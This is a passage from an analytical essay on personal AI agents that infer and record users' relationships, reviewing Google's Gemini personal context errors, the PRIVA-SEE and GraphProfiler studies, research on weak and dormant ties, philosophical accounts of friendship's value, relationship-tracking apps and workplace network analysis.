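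The main technical problem is the volume of data. Gemini 3, the model behind that version, could take in 1 million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). A person's emails and photos often exceed this by "orders of magnitude". If someone's data came to 100 million tokens, the model could consider at most 1% of it for any one answer, so the system must first choose which 1%. Google calls this selection "context packing".

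Suppose the user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the booking, then for past restaurant reservations, and perhaps looks at saved places and earlier chats. It then writes a list based on the information it selected.

Part of the search uses dense retrieval, in which software converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of the likeness between a question **q** and a document **d** is

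similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system retrieves the documents with the highest scores.

Retrieving documents by their similarity to a request can explain some errors about relationships. Google gives the example of a model that suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user is no longer with. A request about the anniversary resembles last year's restaurant confirmation much more closely than a solicitor's letter about dividing a pension. The system could retrieve the confirmation, miss the letter that indicates the separation, and give an answer that fits everything it has read. If the couple settled matters by phone, there may be no document that records the separation.

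Venkatachary lists several other known problems:

- **Mistaken roles.** The model may take a mother for a grandmother because of ambiguous wording in emails, or call a sibling a friend.
- **Mixing up people.** The user buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday, and the model concludes that the user likes heavy metal.
- **Mixing up times.** The model may treat a deadline that is still to come as already past.
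- **Unfinished events.** The model often takes a confirmation email as proof that something happened, and misses a later cancellation.
- **Lost corrections.** The user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later the model suggests a steakhouse.

The first of these is awkward for Google, since Venkatachary also gives mapping family relationships as an example of what Gemini 3 had become better at. A model can improve a great deal and still get some family relationships wrong, but the paper doesn't report how much it improved or how often it fails.

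Lost corrections may be the most serious problem on the list for an agent that judges relationships. It takes the user one word to correct a mistake about who someone is, which made identifying people look like the safest inference, but the correction only helps if the system retrieves it every time it matters. A user who has said once that Sam is her brother shouldn't have to repeat it before every family birthday.

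Google describes mixing up people as a mistake about the user, whose recommendations fill up with somebody else's music. An agent can also make this mistake about a contact, for example by recording a user's search about depression as a fact about the husband who shares the account. Google says the model tries not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as the user's health, though it will discuss them if asked.

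Google's approach has one clear advantage over a standing page, which is that a wrong guess made for one answer may disappear with that answer. On a standing page, the mistake is still there the next time the agent opens it, and looks like something already known. But the Gemini app can also draw on past chats, which may contain the wrong guess. Google doesn't train the Gemini app's models directly on users' inboxes or photo libraries, but it does train on prompts, responses, and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to produce answers, which could include a mistaken inference about a user's sister.

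### What a model infers from a phone

The most useful measurements come from *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), which examined what an advertising company, rather than a personal agent, could learn by giving a phone's contents to language models. The researchers built an app called PRIVA-SEE, which 465 adults in the United States installed on their own phones for $15 each.

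The app took up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar events and reminders, the phone's current location, and 10 photos. It chose photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots, favourites and anything in a folder with a name like "private". For each contact, the system kept only the name, telephone area code and organisation field. The organisation field was informative because people use it to note how they know someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder".

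Two openly available models from Meta's Llama family then proposed inferences about the user, including their health, politics and relationships. A final step selected the inferences most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Each participant rated five, for a total of about 2,300.

| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
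| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Roughly half were right and nearly a third were wrong. If the extremely inaccurate ones had been spread at random, a participant would have had about a 62% chance of seeing at least one among five (1 − (1 − 0.178)^5).

Radway and colleagues regard these figures as a lower limit on what companies could achieve. They had eight graphics processors and about three minutes per participant, and a large company would have better models and far more data. A personal agent would also have the user's messages, which PRIVA-SEE saw only when one of the 10 photos was a screenshot of them. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible, but a contact record won't necessarily be more accurate than 48.8%. PRIVA-SEE could choose its five most promising guesses about one person, while an agent with a page for everybody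 is supposed to say something even about people it barely knows. The instruction to leave blanks will help only if the agent can tell when it is guessing.

About 11% of the inferences concerned relationships. More of them touched on other people, as the classification by subject shows:

| Subject of the inference | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| The user | 70.3% |
| The user or someone close to them | 23.9% |
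| Family or a relationship | 9.6% |
| A child | 2.2% |
| Someone else | 0.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one inference can have several subjects. Nearly a quarter of the inferences used wording such as "you or someone close to you". One participant rated as accurate an inference that they or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition.

That wording makes an inference much easier to get right. Suppose 5% of people have a certain illness and a user has ten people close to them. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of the eleven has it is 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%. A program that told every such user "you or someone close to you has this illness" would be right about 43% of the time without reading any of their data. That might be good enough for an advertiser, but a contact record has to specify which person is ill, which requires a far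 more precise inference than the one the participant rated.

The participants' explanations of what was wrong resemble Google's list closely:

| What went wrong | Share of inaccuracies | A participant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong income | 33.3% | Described their own income as middle class |
| Wrong date or time | 18.7% | Had been involved in something but no longer was |
| Wrong person | 11.9% | The husband had the high income |
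| Incorrect information used | 10.3% | The address was in the city, not the suburbs |
| Wrong demographic group | 8.6% | Was slightly younger than the age bracket given |
| Misread term | 4.5% | Confused the name of a test with a relationship |

These shares include faults in the model's inferences and in its stated reasons for them. The study examined users' own traits, and the income errors partly reflect a sample with many low earners, so the proportions would be different for contact records. Mistakes about the person and the date would probably matter more in those records. In one case, the model inferred from photos of somebody beside a horse that the user owned a horse or rode often, but the rider was the user's daughter.

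Participants rated inferences as accurate somewhat more often when the model's reasoning mentioned calendar entries (59.3%) than when it mentioned contacts (53.9%). Calendar entries are often explicit, such as "ultrasound" written beside a name. An address book alone probably reveals little about whether two people get on.

### How people reacted to the inferences

Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of accurate inferences, but with only 27% of extremely inaccurate ones. Accuracy and comfort had a weak positive correlation (Spearman's ρ = 0.263). Among those who disliked an accurate inference, 65.3% said that the subject was sensitive or private.

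Participants sometimes worried about other people's privacy. One participant, shown a correct inference about a connection to addiction recovery, did not want it to be "obvious who in my life is in recovery". Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher quoted by Tech Times UK on Muse, says more generally that correct and incorrect inferences are both concerning, for different reasons.

Radway and colleagues also asked participants, before and after, how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to their calendar, contacts, photos and location. Answers were on a five-point scale. Leaving out the terms for accuracy and for comfort with the inferences, the statistical model was

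log[P(answer ≤ *k*) / P(answer > *k*)] = θ_*k* − β × *after* − *u*,

where *k* is a point on the scale, *after* is 0 before the app and 1 afterwards, and *u* is how comfortable that person generally is. The θ's set the boundaries between neighbouring answers. A negative β means that the same person tends to give lower answers after seeing the inferences.

Comfort fell for all four kinds of data, most for photos and least for contacts, where it was already quite low. About 52% of participants said they would change how they grant permissions, 28% said they wouldn't, and 13 people said they would now be more comfortable sharing.

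This is decent evidence that people don't foresee what a model can do with their data, but weaker evidence of how they will behave. The study had no comparison group that handed over data without seeing inferences, so the repeated privacy notices alone could have lowered the second set of answers. Radway and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern because they thought the researchers wanted it. About half of those eligible never took part, perhaps including many who would not give an unfamiliar app their address book for $15.

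The low starting point for contacts still shows that people were reluctant to share an address book with a social media company even before any model had drawn conclusions from it. They may feel differently about an agent that does useful work for them, but the study didn't test this.

### Tracing a conclusion back to the messages

A user who finds "some tension over money" on a page needs to know where it came from. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to show this, although the paper is about what strangers can infer from a person's posts.

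Their software first reads each post separately and extracts people, places, jobs and other items, along with the links between them. It stores these in a knowledge graph, a network in which each item and link keeps a reference to its source post. A language model, GPT-4o in these tests, then answers one question at a time, such as how old the author is, and cites the parts of the graph it relied on. The software follows those citations back to the original posts. It can add new posts without rereading the whole history, which would suit an agent that updates its records every hour.

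The first test used invented users with known traits: age, education, income, location, occupation, place of birth, sex and relationship status. GraphProfiler answered 86.7% of 700 questions correctly. Two earlier methods, which lack this record of sources, scored 88.7% and 88.3%. The marking was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and a correct but less precise location could also count.

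Khan and colleagues tested GraphProfiler on real Reddit comments, but only for age and sex. It was right 80.8% of the time on age and 88.5% on sex, where random guessing would be right about half the time. It typically cited about 3% of a user's comments, or 12 to 14 for a user with 450, the sample average.

To test whether those posts explain the answer, two people judged 100 sets of posts without knowing which ones the software had cited. They found the cited posts supportive in 85% of their judgements and random posts in 33%. They accepted random posts so often that their standard seems loose, and they agreed with each other only 72% of the time. In a stricter test, a model had to infer the trait again from the cited posts alone. It succeeded 51.9% of the time with the cited Reddit posts, against 7.5% with the same number of random ones.

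The citations therefore point to relevant evidence, but often not to enough of it to reach the conclusion independently. Even so, such citations would be useful in a contact record. If the note about tension linked to "You're useless, see you Sunday", the sister would see the mistake at once. But links can't show evidence that is missing from the data, such as the phone call in which a couple agreed to separate. The graph that lets a user check a conclusion also makes it easier for anyone else with access to draw new ones.

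GraphProfiler's scores are weak evidence of whether an agent can judge a friendship. Relationship status is a fact about one person, and an agent can know that somebody is married without knowing how the marriage is going. The software also worked from a person's own posts, often hundreds of them, while a contact record describes someone from the messages they sent to one user. Many people write quite differently to their mother and to their oldest friend.

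### Which error rates exist

Putting these sources beside the earlier studies of closeness shows how little of a contact record anyone has checked.

| What an agent might record | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A contact's personal traits | 48.8% of PRIVA-SEE's inferences accurate, mostly about users themselves | A rate for contacts |
| Who someone is to the user | Google reports mistakes but no rate | A rate for any agent on sale |
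| Whether a fact is about the right person | Wrong person in 11.9% of PRIVA-SEE's inaccuracies | A rate per stored fact |
| Whether a fact is out of date | Wrong date or time in 18.7% of the inaccuracies | A rate per stored fact |
| How close two people are | Gilbert and Karahalios' 87.2%, on the data used to fit the model | A test of an agent's own judgement |
| Tensions, and what a relationship needs | None known | Any measurement |

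The percentages for wrong people and wrong dates are shares of PRIVA-SEE's inaccuracies, not of all its inferences. Confusing two people accounted for 11.9% of the inaccuracies.

Meta and Google are in the best position to fill the gaps. Google refers to "rigorous internal testing", so it may have unpublished error rates. Meta's launch post for Muse doesn't include any. Outside researchers could also do much of this work, since users can export Muse's files. They could ask volunteers to mark each sentence on a sample of pages as right, wrong or impossible to say, and report the results for facts separately from those for judgements about the relationship.

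A volunteer can't always judge whether a recorded fact about a contact is correct. They may sincerely confirm that a friend is happy at work when the friend has been looking for another job. Asking the friend would settle the question, but it would also mean showing them the page. The volunteer and the friend may also disagree about how close they are without either being mistaken, so the researcher would have to decide in advance whose view the page is meant to record.

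A single error rate would also hide where the errors fall and how much each one matters. Suppose an agent is right about 95% of the claims it stores, which would be far better than PRIVA-SEE. If a page holds 12 claims and errors are independent, the whole page has a 0.95^12, or about 54%, chance of being right. A user with 50 such pages would have 600 claims and about 30 errors. Those errors would probably be concentrated on the pages of people who rarely write, because one odd message makes up more of the evidence about them. Even if only one of the 600 claims were wrong, it could be the one about the divorce, and the agent would still offer to book the anniversary dinner.

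## Does closeness show what a relationship is worth?

An agent could estimate closeness perfectly and still misjudge how much a relationship matters. For most people, closeness and value overlap a good deal, but they differ for acquaintances, lapsed friendships, and relatives whom someone loves but avoids. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a relationship valuable, so designers who reduce that value to a score are adopting one of the disputed views, perhaps without noticing.

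### Acquaintances and well-being

Acquaintances score low on closeness by definition. In *Social Interactions and Well-Being*, Sandstrom and Dunn (2014) tested whether they still contribute to people's happiness. In the first study, students were happier and felt more sense of belonging on days when they interacted with more classmates than usual. Two further studies covered everyone the participants dealt with. According to Michigan Public (2023), more than 50 people carried two clicker counters for six days and filled in an online survey every evening. They pressed one counter whenever they talked to someone close to them, and the other for strangers, acquaintances and colleagues they didn't often work with. Contact with weak ties, such as acquaintances, was again associated with greater well-being.

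"Than usual" compares the same student on different days, so the result can't be explained by sociable people being happier than others. A good mood could still make people chattier, though. A coffee shop experiment deals with this problem better. According to a University of Cambridge summary of Sandstrom's research, customers who smiled at the barista, made eye contact and had a brief conversation left in a better mood than customers whom the researchers had told to be efficient.

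None of this shows that any particular acquaintance is valuable. Suppose a user has two long talks with her sister in a week, each worth 10 points of happiness, and 30 brief exchanges with acquaintances, each worth 1 point. The acquaintances together contribute 30 points and the sister 20, although no single acquaintance contributes more than a point or two. An agent that scored people one at a time would correctly rank every acquaintance far below the sister, but it would be wrong to conclude that the user could do without the acquaintances as a group.

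### Getting back in touch

Lapsed contacts are a harder test, because there is no recent communication to base an estimate on. A message count combines the closeness two people have built up over their relationship with the time since they last spoke. *Dormant Ties* (Levin, Walter and Murnighan, 2011) separates the two, and calls a tie dormant after three years without contact. According to earlier research it cites, adults accumulate thousands of ties and actively maintain no more than one or two hundred, so most of a person's ties are dormant.

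The researchers asked 224 executives on business courses in the United States and Canada to contact two such people for advice on an important work project, one who had once been close to them and one who hadn't. The 129 who completed both surveys rated these two people and two others they had already consulted about the project. The researchers drew the second pair at random from each executive's list, one close and one distant where the list allowed it. The table shows the average ratings, where higher is better.

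| Contact | Useful knowledge | Unexpected insights | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, close | 5.63 | 5.07 | 5.86 |
| Current, in between | 5.41 | 4.79 | 5.12 |
| Current, distant | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.17 |
| Dormant, once close | 5.70 | 5.72 | 5.47 |
| Dormant, never close | 5.59 | 5.93 | 4.50 |

Dormant contacts who had once been close were about as useful as close current ones, since the gap of 0.07 could easily be chance. Adjusting for factors such as the contact's competence and the time spent talking widened the gap to 0.27 in favour of the dormant contacts (*p* = 0.020). The contacts in the bottom row had never been close to the executive, and the two hadn't spoken for at least three years, so almost any measure of closeness would rank these contacts last. More surprisingly, the executives still found their advice about as useful as that of close current contacts.

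In this table, the executives trusted close and once-close people more. But the most unexpected insights came from people they had never known well, so no single ranking of relationships can match the order of both columns.

Executives were also poor at predicting whose advice would be useful. In a follow-up study, 116 other executives listed ten dormant contacts in order of preference, then consulted their first choice and one of the other nine, picked at random. Among the 95 who reported back, the correlation between a contact's place on the list and the usefulness of the advice was −0.074, so rank accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in usefulness. This is a problem for an agent trained to match its user's own ranking, because a user knows best who feels close but may have little idea who will be helpful.

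The executives chose whom to contact for a course assignment, often picking people they expected to reply, so these results don't show that contacting a random old acquaintance is a good idea. The results also measure only help with work. One executive had a conversation that felt "as if we had been talking regularly for the past seven years" but was no use for the project. By the researchers' measure that reconnection failed, though hardly anyone would call it worthless.

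### Aristotle's three kinds of friendship

Relationships can produce happiness and good advice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle thought that only some friendships exist for the sake of such benefits. In a friendship of use, each person likes the other for what they get out of it, as business partners might. In a friendship of pleasure, they enjoy each other's company. In a friendship of character, two good people each want what is good for the other, for the other's own sake. Aristotle considered this last kind rare and slow to form. Such friendships are also useful and pleasant, but they don't end when they stop being useful.

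A score could measure the first kind fairly well, because favours often leave traces in a mailbox. Pleasure is harder to measure, though jokes and freely chosen evenings together are some evidence of it. Character friendship would be the hardest, because it is distinguished by motive. Two people may each drive a friend to hospital, one out of concern and the other hoping to borrow the car, and the calendar entry will be the same.

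Aristotle also observed that complaints are most common in friendships of use, where each side watches what it is getting. Someone who starts to count favours in a friendship of character might therefore turn it into one of use. This doesn't have to happen, since a person can notice that a friend has paid for the last three dinners and simply pay for the next one.

Aristotle's remarks on absence apply to the invented user's old friend. He wrote that distance interrupts the activity of a friendship without ending the friendship, although a very long absence seems to make people forget it. A measure of recent messages can show only that the activity has stopped, not whether the friendship has ended.

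### A shared history, or the person

In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that love is a way of valuing a relationship and the person one has it with, and that the reason for love is the relationship itself rather than qualities such as wit or kindness. If a friend's wit were the reason for the friendship, there would be a better reason to befriend a wittier stranger, and the friend would be replaceable. But the stranger would lack the history the user shares with her friend, who may, for example, have lived with her while her father was dying.

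Traits would be the easiest thing for a recommender to compare, but a score built on them would have the fault Kolodny describes. An agent would do better to use the relationship's history, since years of messages may show who was present at which events in more detail than the user remembers. But the amount of history in the archive doesn't show how much that history matters. A week of nursing somebody through an illness may leave two texts, while ten years in the same office may leave 20,000 emails.

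Samuel Scheffler argues in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997) that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of reasons to do things for the other person. One friend may be owed a hospital visit, another an apology, and a third some time alone. A record that gives all three a value of 0.8 leaves out what each is owed, even if the 0.8 is accurate.

Scheffler also holds that people have responsibilities arising from relationships they have good reason to value, even if they don't value them. On his view, a father who ranks his young daughter below his golf partners has made a mistake, and an agent that learned its ranking from him would reproduce it. To correct him, the agent would have to judge which relationships he ought to value, which goes well beyond estimating how close he feels to anyone. Neither Scheffler's account nor Kolodny's gives a reason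 to think that keeping records is harmful in itself. On Kolodny's, a reminder of what two people have been through together could even help sustain their friendship.

In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), David Velleman argues that love is a response to the value of the person, not to the relationship. Following Kant, he understands this value as a dignity that everybody has equally and that can't be compared or exchanged. He thinks we love only a few people because we see that value in only a few, through their particular ways of talking and behaving. Kolodny objects that a value everyone shares can't explain why a parent has a reason to love their own child and not the neighbour's. Velleman can reply that we don't need a reason to love one person rather than another.

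If Velleman is right, an accurate score of people's value would give the user's mother and the plumber the same number, so it couldn't be used to rank them. An agent could still estimate whom the user loves, but that is a fact about the user. The agent couldn't rely much on contact for this estimate, because Velleman thinks people can love someone without wanting their company. Someone can love a meddling aunt dearly and dread her visits. On this view, scoring wouldn't change the aunt's worth, but a user who got used to seeing people ranked might begin to treat them as replaceable, an attitude Velleman contrasts with love.

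### Why a friend has no exchange rate

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that friendship and money are incommensurable, by which he meant that neither is better than the other and they aren't equal in value.

Suppose that the user can spend Saturday visiting her old friend or work an extra shift for £200, and judges neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, raising the pay to £201 would make the shift the better choice. Most people in her position would find that the extra pound settles nothing. A scoring system that gives each option a single number, *v*, can't represent this. When neither of two options is better, their numbers have to be equal, so

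*v*(visit) = *v*(£200) and *v*(visit) = *v*(£201), and therefore *v*(£200) = *v*(£201).

But £201 is better than £200, so the scores contradict her preferences.

A critic could say that the visit has an exact value and the user can't tell what it is. Raz has a second argument that doesn't depend on this example. Many people would spend a month away from their spouse for a well-paid job, but would be indignant if someone offered them the same sum just to stay away. Raz thinks that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being a friend or a spouse. On his view, someone who did set a price would be incapable of that kind of relationship, rather than mistaken about the amount. If so, scoring a relationship would damage it even if the scores were accurate.

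Raz's argument is about trading friendship for money. It doesn't rule out comparing friends with each other, as people do when two weddings fall on the same day. An agent that puts a sister's message above a cousin's doesn't put a monetary value on either relationship. An agent that managed a freelancer's calendar by weighing dinner with a friend against billable hours would come much closer to the trade Raz had in mind. It could avoid the contradiction by treating the two kinds of value separately and asking the user which she prefers.

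### One thought too many

Even a correct judgement about a relationship may be out of place in someone's mind when they act. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams considered the suggestion that the man should think both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. He wrote that this gives the man "one thought too many". His wife could reasonably hope that the first thought would be enough.

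Williams was criticising moral theories that ask people to justify their attachments from an impartial standpoint. His objection also applies to a closeness score. Missing a friend is the right sort of reason to ring him. If a user rings because her friend's page shows "closeness 0.62, falling", he might well be hurt to find out, even if he enjoyed the call.

Peter Railton replied in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He agreed that something can go wrong, and gave the example of John, an attentive husband who explains his attentiveness by saying that people should help those they are well placed to help. His wife, Anne, would have preferred to hear that he does it for her. But Railton thought a person could avoid John's fault and still have standards for their life as a whole. Such a person acts directly out of love, without calculating, and would change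 how they live if they came to believe that it was doing more harm than good.

Railton's reply allows some record-keeping. Someone who looks through a list of old friends every New Year and realises she has ignored one of them is checking her commitments. When she then calls that friend, she can be thinking entirely about the friend. Writing a birthday in a diary works the same way, and few people object to it.

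Railton's argument gives much less support to an agent that updates its record every hour and sends advice as the user is deciding what to do. The person Railton describes can go for years without consciously consulting the standard. A user who sees a score on a screen is made to think about it each time, and an agent that prompts her before every call makes it hard to act without considering the score. How often the agent checks the relationship against the standard, and whether the check prompts a call or becomes her reason for making it, therefore matter at least as much as the check's accuracy.

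### The quantified relationship

Philosophers debated these questions about apps before agents could read a mailbox. In *The Quantified Relationship*, Danaher, Nyholm and Earp (2018) examined relationship-tracking apps available to couples in early 2017. Some counted sexual encounters. Kouply awarded points for romantic gestures and let couples compete on a leaderboard. Other apps let someone track a partner's location, and Flexispy let them secretly read the partner's messages. Danaher and colleagues considered eight objections and replied to all but the one about privacy, which they set aside because it was widely discussed elsewhere.

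| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The apps don't change behaviour | Early studies of fitness trackers suggest they could, and a useless app does little harm |
| They measure the wrong things | Better measures are possible, such as partners' own ratings, and thoughtful users won't mistake a number for the whole |
| Keeping score turns love into an exchange | Not keeping score can hide an unfair division of work |
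| Surveillance destroys trust | Many couples already lack trust, and openness that both agree to may help |
| People come to value love for its health benefits | They can value it for those and for its own sake |
| The apps reinforce gender stereotypes | This is a serious concern, which calls for public criticism of the developers |
| They make individuals responsible for social problems | Pooled data could also expose such problems |
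| They threaten privacy | None given |

The first reply relies on an analogy between walking more and loving better, and Danaher and colleagues admit that researchers had hardly studied relationship trackers. The reply about keeping score is stronger, because a count can reveal an imbalance that partners might miss. When they rely on informal give and take, the one with more power can do less without either of them quite noticing, and women often end up with most of the housework.

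Their main example is Bethany Soule and Daniel Reeves, a couple who bid against each other over chores. Each names the payment they would want for doing the job, and whoever asks for less does it and receives that amount. The couple report that this feels fair and prevents resentment, and they don't price other parts of their life. Raz's argument doesn't obviously count against them, since they price the washing-up and not each other's company.

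Danaher and colleagues argue for "cautious openness" from three premises: there is no single model of a good relationship, good relationships respect both partners' autonomy and consent, and existing relationships leave plenty of room for improvement. They make an exception for apps that secretly spy on a partner, which they would ban if possible.

Their defence assumes consent, which limits how far it extends to personal agents. Soule and Reeves both agreed to the bidding. When an agent writes a contact record, usually only the user has consented, and the contact may not know the record exists. The 2017 apps also mostly counted what users entered or a sensor measured, whereas an agent may infer "some tension over money" from messages. The paper is also about romantic partners and doesn't cover a system that keeps notes on hundreds of friends, colleagues and cousins.

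Danaher (2018) lists ten commentaries published alongside the article. In one, *Swiping Left on the Quantified Relationship*, Frank and Klincewicz (2018) agree that no single argument defeats relationship tracking but call themselves "cautiously pessimistic". They compare it with the dating app Tinder, which gave new users a boost and secretly scored each user's desirability. Companies design such features to keep customers, and people who sign up for one purpose may end up doing something else. Frank and Klincewicz also expect others to want the data. An employer or insurer might ask for evidence of a stable relationship, and people might find it hard to refuse. On gender, they reply that people will use these apps in a context already known to be bad.

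Their point about hidden design is stronger for an agent than for a chore counter. A user can see why Kouply awarded five points for taking out the rubbish, but may not know why an agent suggested one friend and not another. If the company benefits when users respond to prompts, the agent might learn to suggest whoever gets the quickest response.

In an editorial in the same issue, *I, My Love, and Apps*, Klugman (2018) writes that tracking is attractive partly because a neutral record can settle an argument about who last took out the rubbish. But he has also been on hikes with friends who said afterwards that the walk "didn't count" because their step counter had died. The record had become more important to them than the walk. He quotes a commentary in which Joel Michael Reynolds argues that the makers of tracking technology design it mainly to keep people wanting to use it. A contact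 record can also settle questions of fact, but there is often no right answer for it to give about whether a friendship is flourishing.

### The case for noticing neglect

The philosophical arguments so far mostly count against scoring, but a good argument for some relational inference starts from the user's own values. People neglect those they care about. Citing earlier research, Levin and colleagues write that few ties become dormant because somebody decided to end them, and that most lapse through inattention and inertia as people move house or change jobs. A person who would say without hesitation that an old friend matters to them may go three years without writing.

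Asking users to list the people who matter to them would help, but they will often forget to list the same people they have forgotten to write to. An agent with access to fifteen years of email could find these people. It would have to infer that a long correspondence which stopped in 2021 was with a friend and not a letting agent, and that the user might want to resume it. That inference is useful because it goes beyond what the user has stated.

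The evidence on reconnecting is fairly encouraging. Only one of the executives found that a dormant contact had been angry with him, over something the two had never discussed. Formerly close contacts still shared the executives' outlook about as much as current close contacts did, and had lost only some of the executives' trust. Railton's argument also applies, because a rare reminder can help a person live up to their own standards without becoming their reason for caring.

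Such a reminder needs no score for the value of the friendship. It can use the ratio

*r* = time since last contact / usual time between contacts.

If two friends normally speak once a year, a silence of 14 months gives *r* = 14/12, or about 1.2, which is not unusual. If they used to speak every month, *r* is 14. The ratio describes the record, and "neglect" is one possible explanation for a high ratio.

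The main difficulty is that people also stop writing on purpose. Levin and colleagues expect little benefit from reviving ties that someone cut because of a conflict, and their executives could leave such people out. An agent searching old mail might not know to do so. Let *q* be the probability that a silence is mere drift, *b* the benefit of a reminder in that case, and *c* the harm if the user had cut the person off. A reminder does more good than harm on average only if

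*q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *c*.

If a reminder about an abusive former partner is nine times as bad as a welcome reminder is good, the agent needs to be more than 90% sure that two people stopped talking because they drifted apart before it sends one. Old messages may not support that much confidence, particularly if the two quarreled in person. A user could lower the risk by naming people the agent must never bring up, though this means telling the agent about them.

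The argument therefore supports occasionally asking about people the user may have lost touch with, without ranking friends by worth. Its weakest part is the evidence, since the executives in that study picked the people themselves, wanted help with work, and received no suggestions from software.

### The old friend and the former partner

The invented user ranks her old friend third of five, despite 14 months without contact. Levin and colleagues wouldn't call this tie dormant. They set the cutoff at three years because contact every year or two seemed to them like part of a continuing relationship. An agent that recorded "fading" after 14 months would be mistaking a gap in contact for a decline in the friendship, an error that Aristotle's distinction between a friendship and its activity explains.

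The agent could usefully record more modest facts: when the two last spoke, how often they used to, and who wrote last. Who wrote last may matter most. If the user never answered a long letter her friend sent 14 months ago, she has a specific reason to write, of the sort Scheffler describes, that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how close they are. If the user wrote last, the agent might ask once whether she wants a reminder, but in both cases she should decide what the silence means.

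The user ranks her former partner last, though they exchanged 90 messages and calls in the month. Closeness is a poor guide here, because the number of messages exaggerates the warmth between them and her ranking may understate what she owes. They have a flat to deal with, and she has reasons to be honest and prompt about it however she feels. Aristotle thought that people owe a former friend something for the sake of the past, unless great wickedness caused the break. Velleman goes further and allows that a couple who can't live together may still love each other. The messages about insurance wouldn't settle whether these two do, but the agent can pass on the deadline without knowing.

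When they sell the flat, the 90 messages a month will drop to none. The former partner will soon look far more neglected by *r* than the old friend ever did, because their usual gap between messages was a few hours. An agent that then suggested a friendly call would have mistaken the end of difficult business for a neglected friendship.

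## What happened when employers measured relationships at work?

Employers were drawing conclusions about relationships from message logs years before personal agents did. This is part of people analytics, an employer's use of data about workers, including who communicates with whom, to manage them. Employers mostly wanted to know what a relationship did for the company, for instance whether it carried ideas between departments. That is easier to answer than what a friendship is worth, because they could check their conclusions against the ideas people produced or the projects they finished.

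### Turning logs into a map

The main method is organisational network analysis, in which an analyst converts email, calendar and chat logs into a graph. Each worker is a point, and a line joins any two who communicate. Each line has a weight, such as the number of messages a week. The result depends on what the analyst counts as communication. If sharing a meeting is enough, one meeting of 40 people adds 780 lines, many of them between people who have never spoken.

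In *Better People Analytics*, Leonardi and Contractor (2018) argued that managers should use this method. Companies had mostly analysed facts about individuals, such as education and length of service, but the two researchers argued that patterns of contact were at least as important. The table lists common measures, including several of theirs.

| Measure | What it picks out | What managers take it to show |
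|---|---|---|
| Number of ties (the simplest form of centrality) | Someone in touch with many colleagues | Popularity, or overload |
| Aggregate prominence (another form of centrality) | Someone whose contacts are themselves well connected | Influence |
| Brokerage | Someone whose contacts don't talk to each other | Access to new ideas |
| Isolation | Someone with few or no ties | Disengagement, or a new starter whom nobody has helped |
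| Internal to external contact | A department that talks mostly to itself | A harmful "silo", if the ratio is above 5 to 1 |

Brokerage is Granovetter's argument about weak ties applied to the office. Analysts often measure it with constraint, devised by the sociologist Ronald Burt, on which brokers score low:

*C_i* = Σ_*j* (*p_ij* + Σ_*q* *p_iq* *p_qj*)².

Here *p_ij* is the share of worker *i*'s contact that goes to colleague *j*, and each *q* is someone in touch with both. Suppose Anna divides her contact equally among three colleagues who never talk to each other. Her constraint is 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. Ben also has three colleagues, but all four people talk to each other equally. Each colleague therefore adds (1/3 + 2/9)² to his constraint, for a total of 0.93.

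Leonardi and Contractor describe a study in which Burt asked more than 600 supply chain managers at an electronics company for ideas, which senior executives then rated. Managers with low constraint were significantly more likely to have a valuable idea. Seniority was the only personal attribute that predicted this, and it did so weakly. The result supports the measure, but Burt built the network from a survey, so it doesn't show that an email log would have worked as well. People with good ideas may also attract contacts from other departments.

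In their most striking case, a medical device manufacturer wanted staff to follow new compliance rules. It first recruited the people most colleagues named as influential, but six months later staff still weren't following the rules. Analysts then found the five people with the highest aggregate prominence in each of nine divisions, and the company gave them facts to ease worries about the change. After six months, more than 75% of employees in those divisions had adopted the rules, compared with 15% in seven divisions that hadn't used the method. The difference is large, but the nine divisions also got a second round of persuasion, and the article doesn't say the divisions were chosen at random.

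The same pattern of relationships can be good or bad depending on what a manager wants. Leonardi and Contractor report that, in a study of more than 1,500 teams, close-knit teams with varied outside contacts finished projects faster. For innovation they recommend looser teams, because disagreement helps, but their evidence for this is mainly one successful team in India.

Appearing on the map can also help a worker. Analysts at a consumer goods company found that several departments depended on one mid-level manager, whom the article calls Arvind, to connect them with each other and with suppliers. Contractor arrived with this result on the day of Arvind's retirement party. The company persuaded Arvind to stay several more years while it prepared others to take over.

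### What Microsoft learned from its own staff

Microsoft sent its staff home in March 2020. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2022), Yang, Holtz and colleagues used the change to study working relationships, with data on the emails, calendars, instant messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 US employees for the first half of 2020.

The difficulty was to separate remote work from everything else that happened in the pandemic. Some employees had already worked from home, so the researchers assumed that any change in those people's behaviour had other causes, and subtracted it:

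effect = (change among former office workers) − (change among people already at home).

On this estimate, remote work cut the share of collaboration time people spent with contacts in other groups by about 25% of its earlier level. People both added and dropped fewer collaborators. Remote work increased emails, instant messages and unscheduled calls, but total meeting and call hours fell by 5%.

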